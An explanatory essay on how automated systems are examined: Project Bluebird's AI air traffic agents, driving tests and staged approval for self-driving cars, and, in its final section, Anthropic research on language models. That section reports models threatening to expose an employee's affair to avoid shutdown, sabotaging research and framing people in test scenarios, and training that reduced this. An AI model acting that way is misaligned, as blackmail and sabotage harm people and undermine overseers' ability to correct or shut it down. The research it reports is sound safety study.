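In 2010 Congress required airlines to teach pilots to recognise, avoid and recover from stalls. The FAA issued its detailed rule in November 2013 and gave airlines until early 2019 to introduce training in full stalls and upsets, nearly always in a simulator. In 2016 it added simulator standards, under which airlines can use stall software built without complete flight-test data if a pilot with suitable experience has assessed it, much like the third version in the 737 study. Since December 2019, Europe has required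 new commercial pilots to practise upset recovery in a real aeroplane, where they feel forces that no ordinary simulator can reproduce.

These rules correct the worst features of the old exercise, but surprise is harder to include in a syllabus. David McKenney, an airline captain who helped lead the FAA's working group on stalls, suggested that instructors slip a stall into an unrelated session, low on the approach with the autopilot on. That would be much closer to the conditions at Buffalo, but it would work best the first time, because pilots talk to each other. Inside Science also reports that they can often guess what is coming from the pattern of a simulator session.

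Pilots in a simulator expect something to fail, even when the stall itself is well hidden. In *Technical Challenges of Upset Recovery Training*, Bürki-Cohen recommends realistic radio traffic, distractions and as few pauses as possible to weaken this "simulator mindset". She accepts that it may be impossible to recreate exactly what a pilot would feel in a real upset, because everyone in the simulator knows they are safe.

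## AI agents in the trainee air traffic controllers' examination

Air traffic controllers also train and take examinations in simulators, and Project Bluebird, a British research project, has put two AI agents through an early part of that process. The project is a partnership between NATS (the UK's main provider of air traffic control), the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute (the national institute for data science and AI). It started with £3 million of public money and aimed to produce the first AI system to control airspace in live trials, according to *Propelling the application of artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, an announcement from CANSO, the trade body for air traffic services.

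Controllers' computers already predict where aircraft will go and point out possible conflicts, but the controllers decide what to do about them. Researchers have been trying to automate those decisions since the 1970s. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) blame the slow progress partly on researchers who simplified the job to suit their methods. NATS already had a more realistic test for its own trainees, so the Bluebird team adapted it for software.

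### The course and the examination

New trainees at NATS spend five months on a course called Area Basic. (Area control handles aircraft en route between airports.) They study law, weather and aircraft performance in class, and work through about 30 simulator exercises with an instructor's help. In these exercises they control a fictional piece of airspace, the Medway sector, using a radar screen and paper strips on which they record their instructions. Someone else plays the pilots over the radio. Instructors grade the trainees on six competencies:

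| Competency | What the trainee has to do | Graded for AI agents? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically, using a fail-safe method | Yes |
| Controlling | Give effective instructions to turn, climb and descend | Yes |
| Planning | Anticipate traffic and deal with conflicts early | Yes |
| Coordination | Agree with neighbouring sectors where and at what height aircraft will cross the boundary, and keep to it | Partly |
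| Communication | Use the correct radio phrases and manage the frequency | No |
| Human factors | Respond well to training and recover from mistakes | No |

The trainees then take a set of final exercises they have not seen before. Those who pass move on to more advanced training and are still far from getting a licence.

The Bluebird team spent a year holding workshops with controllers and instructors to turn this course into what they call Machine Basic Training. Developers could run their agents through the practice exercises as often as they liked, but could not see the final ones.

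In the examination, the agent controls traffic in three final exercises of 30 minutes each while an instructor watches. The instructor grades each competency as fully, mostly, partly or not achieved, and writes a report to justify the grades. "Mostly" allows for minor errors, while "partly" means significant errors and cause for concern. A certified assessor then considers the three reports together and declares each competency satisfactory or unsatisfactory. To pass, the agent needs a satisfactory grade in every competency.

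The examination has no pass mark. A small, isolated slip is unlikely to fail a candidate, but the assessor looks for errors that recur. The result depends on expert judgement, as it does in the competency grading of airline pilots.

### What the agents did not have to do

The agents sent their instructions to the simulator as text commands in a fixed format, several at once if needed, and did not have to talk to anyone. A human controller has to speak to one pilot at a time on a shared frequency, listen as the pilot repeats the instruction, and correct any mistake. If a pilot mishears "two six zero" as "two eight zero" and nobody notices, the aeroplane may climb into the path of another, even if the controller's plan was good. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) reports that the project's simulator can simulate pilots who misinterpret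 instructions, but the examination did not cover catching such errors.

The human factors competency is harder to adapt for AI agents. Software has no attitude to training, but it can make a mistake and then have to deal with the consequences. It may also receive faulty data or run out of time to finish a calculation. Carvell and colleagues expect a machine version of this competency to be a critical part of their future work.

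The team also settled most of the agreements with neighbouring sectors in advance. A satisfactory grade for coordination therefore meant mainly that aircraft left at the agreed place and height. It is weak evidence that the agent could negotiate a change with a busy controller in the next sector.

These omissions make sense in a research project, because they let developers concentrate on keeping aircraft apart. They also mean an agent could pass Machine Basic Training without meeting the standard for human trainees, because a trainee with an unsatisfactory grade for communication would fail the course.

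### Hawk and Falcon

The two candidates, Hawk and Falcon, were prototypes. Hawk follows rules that its developers wrote after interviewing experts, studying the training materials and discussing its practice runs with instructors. Some of the rules resolve conflicts, and others shorten routes and get aircraft to their cruising heights sooner. Falcon is an optimiser. It represents each aircraft's plan as a series of points and heights, and searches many variations for a combination that is safe and efficient and gets every aircraft to its agreed exit.

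Neither of the two AI agents is a learned system. Nobody trained them on the practice exercises in the machine-learning sense, so their results can't show whether what an agent learns from one set of exercises carries over to another. The study tests the examination itself, specifically whether instructors can grade software this way and whether their grades are informative.

| Agent and date | Competencies graded satisfactory | Competencies graded unsatisfactory |
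|---|---|---|
| Hawk, January 2025 | None | All four |
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, planning and controlling |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Coordination, planning and controlling | Safety |

The written reports were more useful to the developers than the grades. In January, three of Hawk's aircraft missed their exit heights. One missed by so much that it affected two other sectors, and Hawk did not try to make it circle to lose the extra height. The assessor also found Hawk's plans short-sighted. The developers changed Hawk's rules so that it would identify conflicts earlier and position aircraft in advance. In August, every aircraft left at the right height, and the assessor noted the better planning.

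Falcon did well on coordination because its developers required every plan to meet the exit heights. It scored lower than Hawk on controlling, partly because it chose highly optimised routes over the orderly, repeatable techniques that the college teaches. An unfamiliar route can be perfectly safe, but if a human has to supervise the agent or take over from it, a predictable plan is safer than one the human can't follow.

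In CANSO's interview *Exploring the potential of AI*, Richard Cannon, who leads the research at NATS, gave a further reason for the first round of failures. One agent could not plan fast enough for an exam in real time, so the team limited how far ahead it looked, and its long-term planning suffered. Cannon concluded that the agent lacked processing power and that its design was sound. He also said that "a pass or fail wasn't the aim". That is reasonable for a prototype, but slow thinking would not excuse a trainee's failure, because thinking fast enough is part of the job.

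Hawk's improvement should also be interpreted with caution. Carvell and colleagues refer to "the 3 summative exercises used to assess the agents", which suggests that Hawk took the same three both times. Before the second attempt, its developers had read detailed reports on the first. The changes they describe are general, and nothing indicates that they tailored the rules to particular exercises, but the exercises were no longer fully hidden. The US rules for reactor operators would have required new or substantially altered scenarios. The college has 12 versions of the assessment, so a retest on fresh exercises should be possible, but the team has not reported one.

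### Why the agents failed on safety

Neither agent failed because it let aircraft get too close. The assessor recorded no loss of separation by Falcon but found several situations in which it had not "ensured" safety. According to the comments on Hawk, which the paper does not tie to either round, the agent also kept the aircraft apart throughout but gave one unsafe instruction and failed six times to ensure separation.

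A controller ensures separation by giving instructions that will keep the aircraft apart even if no further instruction follows. Suppose one airliner is cruising at 30,000 feet. The pilot of another, at 26,000 feet, wants to climb to 34,000, and in three minutes the two aircraft will come within 5 miles of each other. If the second aeroplane climbs at 2,500 feet a minute, it will reach 31,000 feet in two minutes, safely above the first with a minute to spare. The controller could clear it straight to 34,000 feet, and usually nothing would go wrong.

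But if the aeroplane is heavy and climbs at only 1,500 feet a minute, after three minutes it will be at 30,500 feet, just 500 feet above the other. The controller would have to notice this and intervene in time. A controller who ensures separation clears the aeroplane to 29,000 feet first, and to 34,000 only once the two have passed. If the radio fails in the meantime, the aeroplane levels off 1,000 feet below the other.

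The extra caution is justified because predictions of this kind are often poor. Pepper and colleagues compared predictions with a week of real flights from July 2019. For descending Boeing 737-800s, the industry's standard model had an average error of about 1,000 feet a minute in the rate of descent, compared with about 570 for Bluebird's own model.

The simulated aircraft in the college's exercises are much more predictable. They do not vary at random in weight or climb rate as real ones do, according to Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity of an AI-enabled Digital Twin*. An agent with a good model of these aircraft could therefore cut things fine without ever being caught out. A computer that merely counted losses of separation would have given Hawk and Falcon full marks for safety, and it took an instructor to see that some of their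 plans left no room for error. (Three half-hour runs would also be far too few to reveal a rare loss of separation.)

The method's margin matters for AI agents as well as people. An agent's constant attention would be little help if the radio failed, a pilot responded late, or a human had to take over and found two aircraft that would conflict within a minute. Agents may still need less of a margin than people, because software doesn't get distracted and can check every aircraft each time the radar updates, about every six seconds.

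The team has since tried to quantify the instructors' standard. Keane and colleagues describe a "technical safety" measure that projects each aircraft's path forward with wide margins for uncertainty and checks that separation would hold without further instructions. Developers could use such a measure to score thousands of practice runs, more than any instructor has time to watch. They would still need instructors to check that agents with high scores control traffic safely.

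### Whether instructors agree

A test that relies on judgement is only useful if different judges reach similar conclusions. The team replayed 19 runs of about half an hour each, some by human trainees and some by agents, and at least seven instructors independently graded each one.

Two statistics summarise how far they agreed. Spearman's rho compares the order in which two instructors rank the runs. It is 1 if the orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated, and its average here was 0.59. Kendall's W measures agreement across the whole group, on a scale from 0 to 1, and came to 0.64. This second figure adds little to the first. If m instructors all grade the same runs, then

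W = (1 + (m − 1) × average rho) ÷ m

With eight instructors, an average rho of 0.59 gives (1 + 7 × 0.59) ÷ 8, or 0.64.

Carvell and colleagues call the agreement strong, but "moderate" seems a better word. They shuffled the grades at random many times and never got close to the real figures, which rules out chance. But agreement can be better than chance and still be weak, and with a rho of 0.59, two instructors can rank the same runs quite differently. Rank correlation also doesn't show whether one instructor marks everyone harshly, although the team got similar results from a statistic that does.

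The instructors graded agents about as consistently as they graded trainees. This suggests that grading an agent did not confuse them, though 19 runs are too few to rule out a modest difference in consistency. The study tested only the instructors' grades, and does not report whether two assessors given the same three reports would reach the same verdict.

### Whether the simulator matches

The agents took the examination in Bluebird's "digital twin" rather than the college's own simulator. The twin is a virtual copy of the airspace over England and Wales handled by NATS's London centre, and it can also reproduce the Medway exercises. If aircraft climbed or turned differently in the twin than in the college's simulator, a conflict that an examiner had designed might disappear.

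To check this, the team took trainees' instructions from the college simulator, entered them in the digital twin at the same moments, and compared the aircraft's positions in the two systems. Instructors had advised that errors of up to 2.5 nautical miles or 500 feet were unlikely to change the conflicts. In the three final exercises, errors averaged 0.17 to 0.26 nautical miles horizontally and 10 to 37 feet vertically. In the worst of the three, about 8 per cent of aircraft exceeded the limits, and the team checked those by hand. Pepper and colleagues found that average errors in the 31 practice exercises were also well within the limits.

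These results show that one simulator closely copies another. To support broader uses of the digital twin, Keane and colleagues are building an assurance case, a structured argument that links a main claim to its evidence. Their main claim is that the twin is accurate and realistic enough for its intended uses, which include training agents on real sectors of airspace. They break this down into claims about the data, the virtual airspace, the predicted flight paths and the connection to the agents.

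The assurance case is unfinished, and Keane and colleagues do not yet claim to have proved their point. They also leave open whether anyone can assure the digital twin and an agent separately. An agent trained in a simulator may have adapted to the simulator's errors, and the twin and the agent could behave unexpectedly together even if each looks sound alone. NATS has also used a platform derived from the digital twin to assess human applicants for controller training, in autumn 2025, according to NATS (2026).

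### Agents that learn

In their 2026 paper, Pepper and colleagues counted five mature agents, at least one of them trained by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Only Hawk and Falcon took the 2025 examinations. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, a case study based on the project, presents a plausible near-future scenario in which a reinforcement-learning agent has passed Machine Basic Training and is about to advise a controller on live traffic. It adds that the UK has no established regulatory route for deploying such an agent.

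The published results for a learned agent come from a far easier task. Carvell, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control*, trained a small neural network to steer two airliners through a simple artificial sector. Both aircraft flew at 30,000 feet, and the agent could only turn them left or right. After about 30 million practice steps, it let them come within 5 nautical miles of each other in 1 of 100 test runs. An agent with a wider choice of turns, and so more to learn, did so in 9. The better agent also averaged 81 instructions per run. If a run lasted the full half-hour, that would be one every 22 seconds for two aircraft, which is far too often for a busy radio frequency.

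The researchers generated the training and test scenarios by the same random process, so the agent faced new starting positions and routes but not a new kind of problem. The college's final exercises would be a harder test of generalization, because training specialists wrote them by hand and they involve more traffic, with aircraft climbing and descending. No learned agent appears to have taken them yet.

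Language models have been tested very differently. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Cooperative Tactical Deconfliction* (2026), a study of models that keep small drones apart, reports that researchers in air traffic control have mostly used language models to interpret requests, supply knowledge or help with reasoning, while other software does the controlling. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) instead put nine models in the controller's role in realistic conversations with pilots. It compared their words with a human controller's using ROUGE-L, which scores the overlap between two texts from 0 to 1, and the best score was 0.31.

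That score is hard to interpret, because two good controllers might solve the same conflict with different instructions. The models did much better when they were given the true conversation so far than when they built on their own earlier replies, so errors were evidently accumulating. Giving the models an example transcript made eight of the nine sound more like a controller but did not improve their marks from an automated judge. The researchers recommend keeping current models out of direct control. Their test focuses on communication, which Machine Basic Training leaves out, and does not show whether the aircraft would have stayed apart.

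### The trial on live traffic

Project Bluebird's next big test was to be a "shadow" trial in 2026. Karp and Iannotta explain in *Aerospace America* that an agent would receive live data about real flights and give instructions to copies of those aircraft in the digital twin. The team would then compare its decisions with those of the controllers on duty. Data would flow only one way, so the agent could not affect a real flight.

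Such a trial would expose an agent to real weather, real pilots and traffic not designed as an exercise, but it would still be partly a simulation. As soon as the agent turned an aircraft that the human controller had left alone, the simulated copy would diverge from the real aircraft, and its later movements would depend on the digital twin's predictions. In an earlier trial with recorded traffic, an agent controlled a sector above London while human controllers handled the one above it. The Turing Institute called the results "promising", but Karp and Iannotta report no grades.

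The project has scaled back its stated ambitions since it began. NATS's *Project Bluebird* page now says that the agents could help and potentially advise controllers. NATS's *Award winning AI research for the future of UK airspace* (2026), an update from March, gives no results from the live trial, and neither does an article by a project researcher that Stuff republished in August.

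## Driving tests for automated vehicles

A car driven by software took a human-style exam almost 13 years before Hawk and Falcon did. On 1 May 2012, a Toyota Prius driven by Google's software passed a 22-kilometre test in Las Vegas with two officials from Nevada's Department of Motor Vehicles in the back. Popular Science's *Nevada Issues a Driver's License to Google's Self-Driving Car* (2012) reported that the car had been required to drive "flawlessly" and was the first autonomous vehicle licensed to use the nation's roads without human intervention.

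### What happened in Las Vegas

The examiners' records, which Harris obtained under freedom of information law for *How Google's Autonomous Car Passed the First U.S. State Self-Driving Test*, give a less flattering account. Google had already mapped the area. It proposed the route, which the department accepted, and limited the roads and weather the car could encounter. Google engineer Chris Urmson sat in the driver's seat, and for each situation the examiners noted whether the car drove itself, needed some help or handed over to him completely.

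The Prius did well in ordinary traffic. It stopped for pedestrians, merged onto a freeway and dropped back when a bicycle weaved in front of it. At a partly closed road, though, it switched back and forth between automatic and manual control and then braked to a halt, so Urmson had to take over. It also needed help with some turns. Google's engineers took control twice in all, and a human candidate would normally fail a driving test if the examiner had to do that.

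The examiners did not test the car at roundabouts or railway crossings, on unpaved roads, or in school zones. Google had warned them that roundabouts were particularly challenging, and the head of the department, Bruce Breslow, told colleagues, "We can't fail an applicant for not being able to navigate a traffic circle". Google gave written assurances that its cars could handle roundabouts and rain, neither of which the car encountered during the test.

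After a second drive in Carson City, a committee granted Google a licence to test the car in Nevada. The licence did not approve the car for sale, and it permitted less than the headlines implied. Google did most of its later testing in California and let the licence lapse in May 2013, so the lenient marking did little harm. But the result is almost worthless as evidence of how well the car drove, because Google had chosen what the test covered. Popular Science's *Google vs The DMV* adds that the company lobbied for different tests than officials wanted.

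### Mcity's two tests

Researchers at Mcity, a mock town with traffic lights and roundabouts run by the University of Michigan, have designed a stricter driving test. Henry Liu, who heads Mcity, told reporters that American regulation of self-driving cars is "reactive". According to Fortune (2024), the cars have to meet the same federal standards as any passenger vehicle, and the government looks into their driving only after a serious incident. Liu wants the cars to be tested before such an incident, possibly through a voluntary test.

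The first part of his team's examination is the Driver Licensing Test, which covers basic competence. Mcity's researchers wrote in The Hill that they had roughly 50 tests and hundreds of driving scenarios. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates the method on 14 situations from an existing library, which together represent the types of crash that make up 71.5 per cent of crashes in city driving.

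Each situation then has to become a set of exact cases. For a car cutting in ahead, the researchers extracted 11,701 real examples from traffic recordings. They defined each case by the gap between the cars and the difference in their speeds, and used these to calculate how hard the car behind would have to brake to avoid a collision. They ranked the cases by comparing that figure with how hard human drivers had braked in the recordings.

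| Risk level | Braking needed, compared with human drivers | Used in the test? |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | Among the gentlest 20% | No |
| Low | Harder than 20–90% of drivers | Yes |
| Medium | Harder than 90–99% | Yes |
| High | Harder than 99% | Yes |
| Infeasible | Harder than any driver in the data | No |

This is somewhat like the ranking of birds that engine testers use, and nobody has a similar ranking for the emergencies a pilot may face. But it works only within one kind of situation, so a car that avoids a crash in the hardest cut-in may still hit a pedestrian.

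Testers run every case three times, and a single collision fails the whole test. A US reactor operator, by contrast, can fail a critical task and still get a licence.

Liu and colleagues tested Autoware, a widely used open-source driving program, in simulations of all 14 situations, and it passed six. It avoided pedestrians at a marked crossing in all 50 cases, but when pedestrians crossed elsewhere, it hit them in 26 of 33 cases. In one of these collisions, which the researchers had graded low-risk, the pedestrian was nearly 15 metres away at the start and the car braked late and weakly. An examiner who watched only the marked crossing would have wrongly concluded that the car stops for pedestrians. Autoware also failed all 51 cases in which an oncoming car drifted into its lane.

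Mcity's researchers wrote in The Hill that the licensing test had exposed "several behavior deficiencies" in a range of commercial systems too, and that the developers had to change their algorithms to correct them. The University of Michigan (2023) announced that Mcity had also tested a May Mobility vehicle identical to those intended for a shuttle service in Detroit.

Liu and colleagues give details for one commercial car, a Tesla Model 3 running Full Self-Driving software. On the Mcity track, it encountered a dummy car turning across its path and a dummy child crossing the road outside a marked crossing, both mounted on low robotic platforms that a car can safely drive over. It passed all ten cases. Passing the child test is more impressive, since Autoware mostly failed it, but ten cases at about 20 miles an hour show little more than that the test can be run on a real car.

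### Making rare crashes common

The second part, the Driving Intelligence Test, has no fixed scenarios. The car drives laps of a simulated Mcity among simulated drivers who sometimes fail to notice a traffic light or another vehicle. In realistic traffic almost every lap would be uneventful, so the testers make one nearby driver at a time much more dangerous than a real one, then correct the results for the added danger.

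Suppose that another driver runs a red light in front of the car once in 100,000 junctions, and the simulator makes this happen once in 100. A crash that results is 1,000 times likelier than it would be on the road, so it counts as a thousandth of a crash. In general, over n laps:

estimated crash rate = (1 ÷ n) × the sum of (crash on lap i) × (p ÷ q)

Here "crash on lap i" is 1 if there was a crash and 0 if not, p is the probability of that lap's events in normal traffic, and q is their probability in the altered traffic. Statisticians call this importance sampling. If the probabilities are right, it gives the same answer on average as ordinary driving but takes far fewer laps.

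After about 3,500 laps, Liu and colleagues estimated that Autoware would crash about once every 330 miles. Human drivers in Michigan crash about once every 330,000 miles. The test also found faults that nobody was looking for. On one small roundabout, if another car edged in at a particular position, Autoware replanned its path and then got stuck. Its developers fixed the bug after the team reported it. Elsewhere, Autoware kept going when it had the right of way, even when other drivers clearly weren't going to stop.

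The estimate depends on the simulated traffic being realistic, and the evidence for that is weaker than it looks. The simulated human drivers crash 2.93 times per million miles, against 3.00 in the state's records, and the paper presents this as confirmation. But the researchers had used the same records to set how often simulated drivers make mistakes, so they should have expected a close match. They also gave Autoware the exact position of every road user, so they tested its decisions but not its perception. Neither problem could overturn the finding that Autoware is worse than human drivers, because it is a thousand times worse, but either could reverse the result for a car that was slightly better or slightly worse than a human driver.

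### The case for a licence

Sivak and Schoettle (2015), in *Should We Require Licensing Tests and Graduated Licensing for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, gave a reason for testing these cars as drivers: manufacturers use different sensors, maps and software, so the cars will differ in ability, as people do. They also noted that American examiners check a candidate's eyesight, knowledge of the rules and handling of the car, but never whether the candidate would recognise a fallen power line or a flooded road, presumably because everyone can. Computers were bad at this in 2015, so Sivak and Schoettle argued that a car should be able to recognise such things as well as a person can.

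They would allow restricted licences. A manufacturer confident in its car except in darkness and snow could have it tested for other conditions, then bring back an upgraded version for a full licence. They rejected the system used for teenagers, who must complete months of easy driving before they are allowed to drive in harder conditions, because a car that lacks the equipment or programming for a situation will not gain it by practising in easier ones. This is true of a missing night-vision sensor but less true of a learned system, since developers can retrain it on whatever their cars have encountered.

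Whoever writes the marking scheme also has to decide whether a car passes by obeying the law or by breaking it. Human drivers routinely exceed the speed limit a little and roll through stop signs, and a car that merges onto a fast road at exactly the legal speed can be a hazard.

Pfotenhauer, Wentland and colleagues (2026) argue in *Driver's licenses for autonomous systems* that familiar licensing routines, such as driving exams, may build public trust in autonomous systems better than technical checklists. The British Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026) reports findings consistent with this from workshops with the public. Participants described good driving in terms of behaviour and seldom in terms of statistics. One proposed the advanced driving exam as a benchmark, and others liked the idea.

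Trust in an automated car is only useful if the car deserves it, and a familiar ceremony can produce trust without much evidence. A trade fair in Munich offered an "Autonomous Driver Licence" in September 2025. According to the Technical University of Munich's *Autonomous Driver Licence* (2025), inspectors from the testing company DEKRA would try out each system before the fair, and successful entrants would receive a symbolic licence at a press event. The university planned to record the route in February and give entrants the data for free. The organisers were open about the licence being symbolic, and every car needed a safety driver. Still, a visitor watching the handover could not easily have told this licence from one backed by strong evidence.

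Liu makes the more practical argument that passing a test would reduce the resistance companies face from cities they want to enter. He also says any company ready for large-scale deployment should find it easy to demonstrate basic competence. According to Fortune, he concedes that no test could prevent every crash.

### The case for staged approval

The best-known objection comes from the philosophers Alex John London and David Danks in *Regulating Autonomous Vehicles* (2018). They argue that a human driving test is short because it assumes that someone who knows the rules and can drive a simple course also has the abilities needed to drive anywhere. They say that no existing regulator can assess whether a vehicle has those abilities.

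The human driving test is brief for what it licenses. *Challenges for trustworthy autonomous vehicles* (2024) opens by asking why people accept drivers with as little as nine hours of lessons, the figure it gives for Germany. Such tests also don't necessarily identify dangerous candidates. *Predicting High-Risk Drivers* (2025) studied one skills examination and found that only the section on rear-end collisions predicted driving risk.

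Sivak and Schoettle had spotted the same untested abilities as London and Danks, and would add them to the examination. London and Danks think the list can never be finished, because an automated car, instead of a human, works out what sort of situation it is in. Cruise control holds a speed, and a human decides whether the road is suitable for it. Engineers can write a pass mark for holding a speed, but not for recognising every situation in which the car should do something else.

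They propose that regulators treat the cars like new drugs, which also go into complicated surroundings before anyone fully understands when and why they work. Approval would come in stages:

1. **Early testing.** Developers use simulators and closed tracks to look for the conditions in which the car fails.
2. **Transitional testing.** The car goes onto real roads under close monitoring, starting in ideal conditions and moving to harder ones that the developers have chosen for what they will reveal.
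3. **Confirmatory testing.** Trained engineers supervise the car in ordinary use, log every intervention and measure its reliability. Monitoring continues after approval, as it does for medicines.

The regulator approves the vehicle together with the places and conditions it is meant for. A delivery truck that runs between an airport and three depots would need new evidence before delivering to addresses throughout the city, even if its hardware and software stayed the same. London and Danks are unimpressed by claims such as two million miles without an accident, because the total doesn't show which situations the car encountered.

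In an article for the World Economic Forum (2018), an engineer who develops automated shuttles also recommended testing automated vehicles the way new medicines are tested.

The proposal has drawbacks, which London and Danks mostly accept. Development would be slower, and companies would have to disclose confidential data to a powerful new agency that they might come to influence. Cyclists and pedestrians would also be part of an experiment they hadn't agreed to, unlike patients in a drug trial. London and Danks reply that some learning on public roads is unavoidable under any system, and that it is better done under an agency with the power to stop it. This seems right, but their only answer to the complaint about consent is that the alternatives are worse.

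Mcity's second test partly answers their main objection, because dangerous situations arise in it without anyone having listed them. But those situations are still limited by what the programmers put into the simulation. Liu and colleagues simulated inattentive drivers in daylight and dry weather, so a flooded street would never have appeared, however many laps the vehicle drove. Supporters of a licence argue more convincingly that each stage of the drug-trial model needs some standard for moving to the next. London and Danks leave that standard to the agency, and a demanding driving test would be a sensible condition for leaving the closed track.

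### How approval works in 2026

Singapore comes closest to using a driving test in that way. An automated vehicle there must pass a first "milestone" assessment, on a closed circuit that imitates local streets, before the Land Transport Authority allows it to begin trials on public roads with a safety operator on board. Harder assessments follow as the developer asks for fewer restrictions. Vehicles for a shuttle service in the Punggol district began their road trials under this system in late 2025.

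Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle satisfies the "self-driving test" if its makers designed it to travel autonomously and it can do so safely and legally. The test does not involve a drive with an examiner. The Act also requires the government to publish safety principles aimed at making these vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. In June 2026 the Department for Transport proposed setting the standard at exactly that level. The department considers this higher than the standard of the average driver, because the average includes people who are distracted or drunk. Critics told the department that the standard was too low for machines that don't get tired, while companies answered that nobody has defined or measured a higher one.

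"Careful and competent" driving is easier to picture than to measure. The agency that runs Britain's driving tests has worked with the vehicle approval authority on a set of behavioural competencies for automated vehicles, based on how the agency already assesses driving. Airlines made the same change with pilots when they moved from a list of manoeuvres to broad abilities.

The full Act is not due to take effect until late 2027, but a pilot scheme already lets companies apply to run vehicles with no safety driver. Under the Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026), officials mainly review the company's safety case, an assurance case (like the one for Bluebird's digital twin) that must show the vehicle is free from unreasonable risk. According to Jones Day's *Driverless Vehicles on British Roads*, they then test the system on roads, on a track and in simulation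 to confirm the company's claims. The first passenger permits are expected to last no more than 12 to 18 months, and operators must report events such as collisions within 24 hours. The scheme looks much like London and Danks's model, with a driving test as one piece of evidence.

By early September nobody had used this route for passengers. Uber and the British company Wayve started offering rides in London that month, but the cars have ordinary private-hire licences, which require a human driver (Popa, 2026, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*). The trial involves up to 15 cars and lasts one year, according to Nordqvist (2026, *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London*).

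Any driverless service in London would also need Transport for London's consent. Companies point to their safety record in America, and the Department for Transport cites research by Waymo, the largest US operator, which found 85 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes than with human drivers over 56.7 million miles. In *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (October 2026), members of the London Assembly Transport Committee said they were unconvinced that such results would carry over to London's more complex streets. London and Danks would call the move from American streets to London's a change of deployment, and would also ask for new evidence.

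A United Nations regulation on automated driving is similar to Britain's approach. It requires vehicles to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, and requires regulators to examine the manufacturer's safety management, test methods and safety case, as well as how the vehicle performs in service. In June the Department for Transport expected the regulation to come into force in early 2027, if countries adopted it.

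### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo grew out of the Google project that took the Nevada test. By the summer of 2025, its cars had driven more than 100 million miles with nobody at the wheel. That September, one drove around a stopped school bus in Atlanta while children were getting off, with the bus's red lights flashing and its stop sign extended. Waymo said the bus had been partly blocking a driveway the car was leaving, and the lights and sign were not visible to the car from there.

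The federal road safety regulator opened an investigation in October. In November, the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo's cars had illegally passed its buses 19 times since the start of the school year, though nobody was hurt.

Every American driver learns to stop for a school bus, so the developers must have anticipated this hazard, but the trouble came from its variations. A car can stop correctly for a bus in plain view and still respond wrongly when the bus is at an odd angle, or move off too soon after stopping. It could easily have passed a road test with one bus on one street. The enormous mileage was not an adequate test either, since only a tiny part of it can have involved a bus letting children off.

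Waymo could correct its whole fleet at once, which no regulator can do with human drivers. It sent out new software by mid-November, and in December it formally recalled 3,067 vehicles, none of which had to visit a garage. But the district had counted five violations in November after Waymo told it about earlier changes, and it recorded more after the recall software was in place. In January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board began an investigation. Updates reach every car as quickly as the original fault did, so each one needs testing on buses at many angles and at every stage of a stop before anyone can call the problem fixed.

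## Language models trained on scenarios that resemble the test

Waymo's trouble with school buses raised the question of whether a correction holds in new situations. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude language models, has tested this more directly. It trained models on scenarios that closely resembled a test they had failed, then checked their behaviour in situations unlike the test. Their test scores improved but their behaviour elsewhere did not, and training that looked nothing like the test worked better.

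### Three dilemmas in fictional workplaces

Developers first train a language model to predict the text in a huge collection of documents, then train it further on examples of how an assistant should behave. In 2025 Anthropic gave Claude control of an email account at a fictional company. The emails showed that the company was about to shut the model down and that an employee behind the decision was having an affair. The model could accept the decision, argue against it or threaten to expose the affair. Models from several developers sometimes made the threat when given this test.

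*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) uses a three-part test. The first part uses blackmail scenarios like this one, the second gives the model a chance to sabotage research, and the third lets it frame someone for a crime. In each part, the model has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. The score is the percentage of runs in which the model takes the unethical option, averaged over the three parts.

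Most of the experiments started from Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Haiku 4.5. Both models had finished their initial training on documents before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so those documents could not have described it.

The researchers think the misconduct came from a gap in the safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of conversations, whereas the tests let the model act through software tools. In this unfamiliar setting, the model seems to have treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in fiction often do. This explanation is supported by the finding that Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Its good behaviour apparently depended in part on playing the character of Claude.

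### Practising for the test

The team first had Claude generate tens of thousands of new dilemmas with the same structure as the tests. They then trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 of the resulting transcripts, all of which showed the assistant resisting temptation. Misconduct fell only from 22 per cent to 15 per cent.

They then changed how the assistant justified its choice by giving it extra instructions while generating the responses, such as to be open about its uncertainty and to work within established rules. They deleted these instructions before training. The assistant behaved properly in both versions, but in the new one it was more likely to explain the ethics of the situation. One assistant noted that altering performance data would be falsification, and planned to complain about an unfair measure through the proper channels. Training on responses like these cut misconduct to about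 3 per cent.

A third dataset moved the dilemma from the AI to a human user, who asks for advice. In one example, a security engineer for a power grid wants to raise the share of the network that automated defences can affect without human approval from 10 per cent to 20 or 25. Claude declines to pick a number. It suggests automating steps that are easy to reverse, and tells the engineer to involve the people who run the grid. The assistant only gives advice, so the format is quite unlike a test in which the model controls an email account.

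| Training added to Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of text | Misconduct in the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Test-like dilemmas, good choices | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Test-like dilemmas, good choices with ethical reasons | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More of the same | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

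The advice dataset matched the best test-like dataset with about one twenty-eighth as many tokens (words or parts of words).

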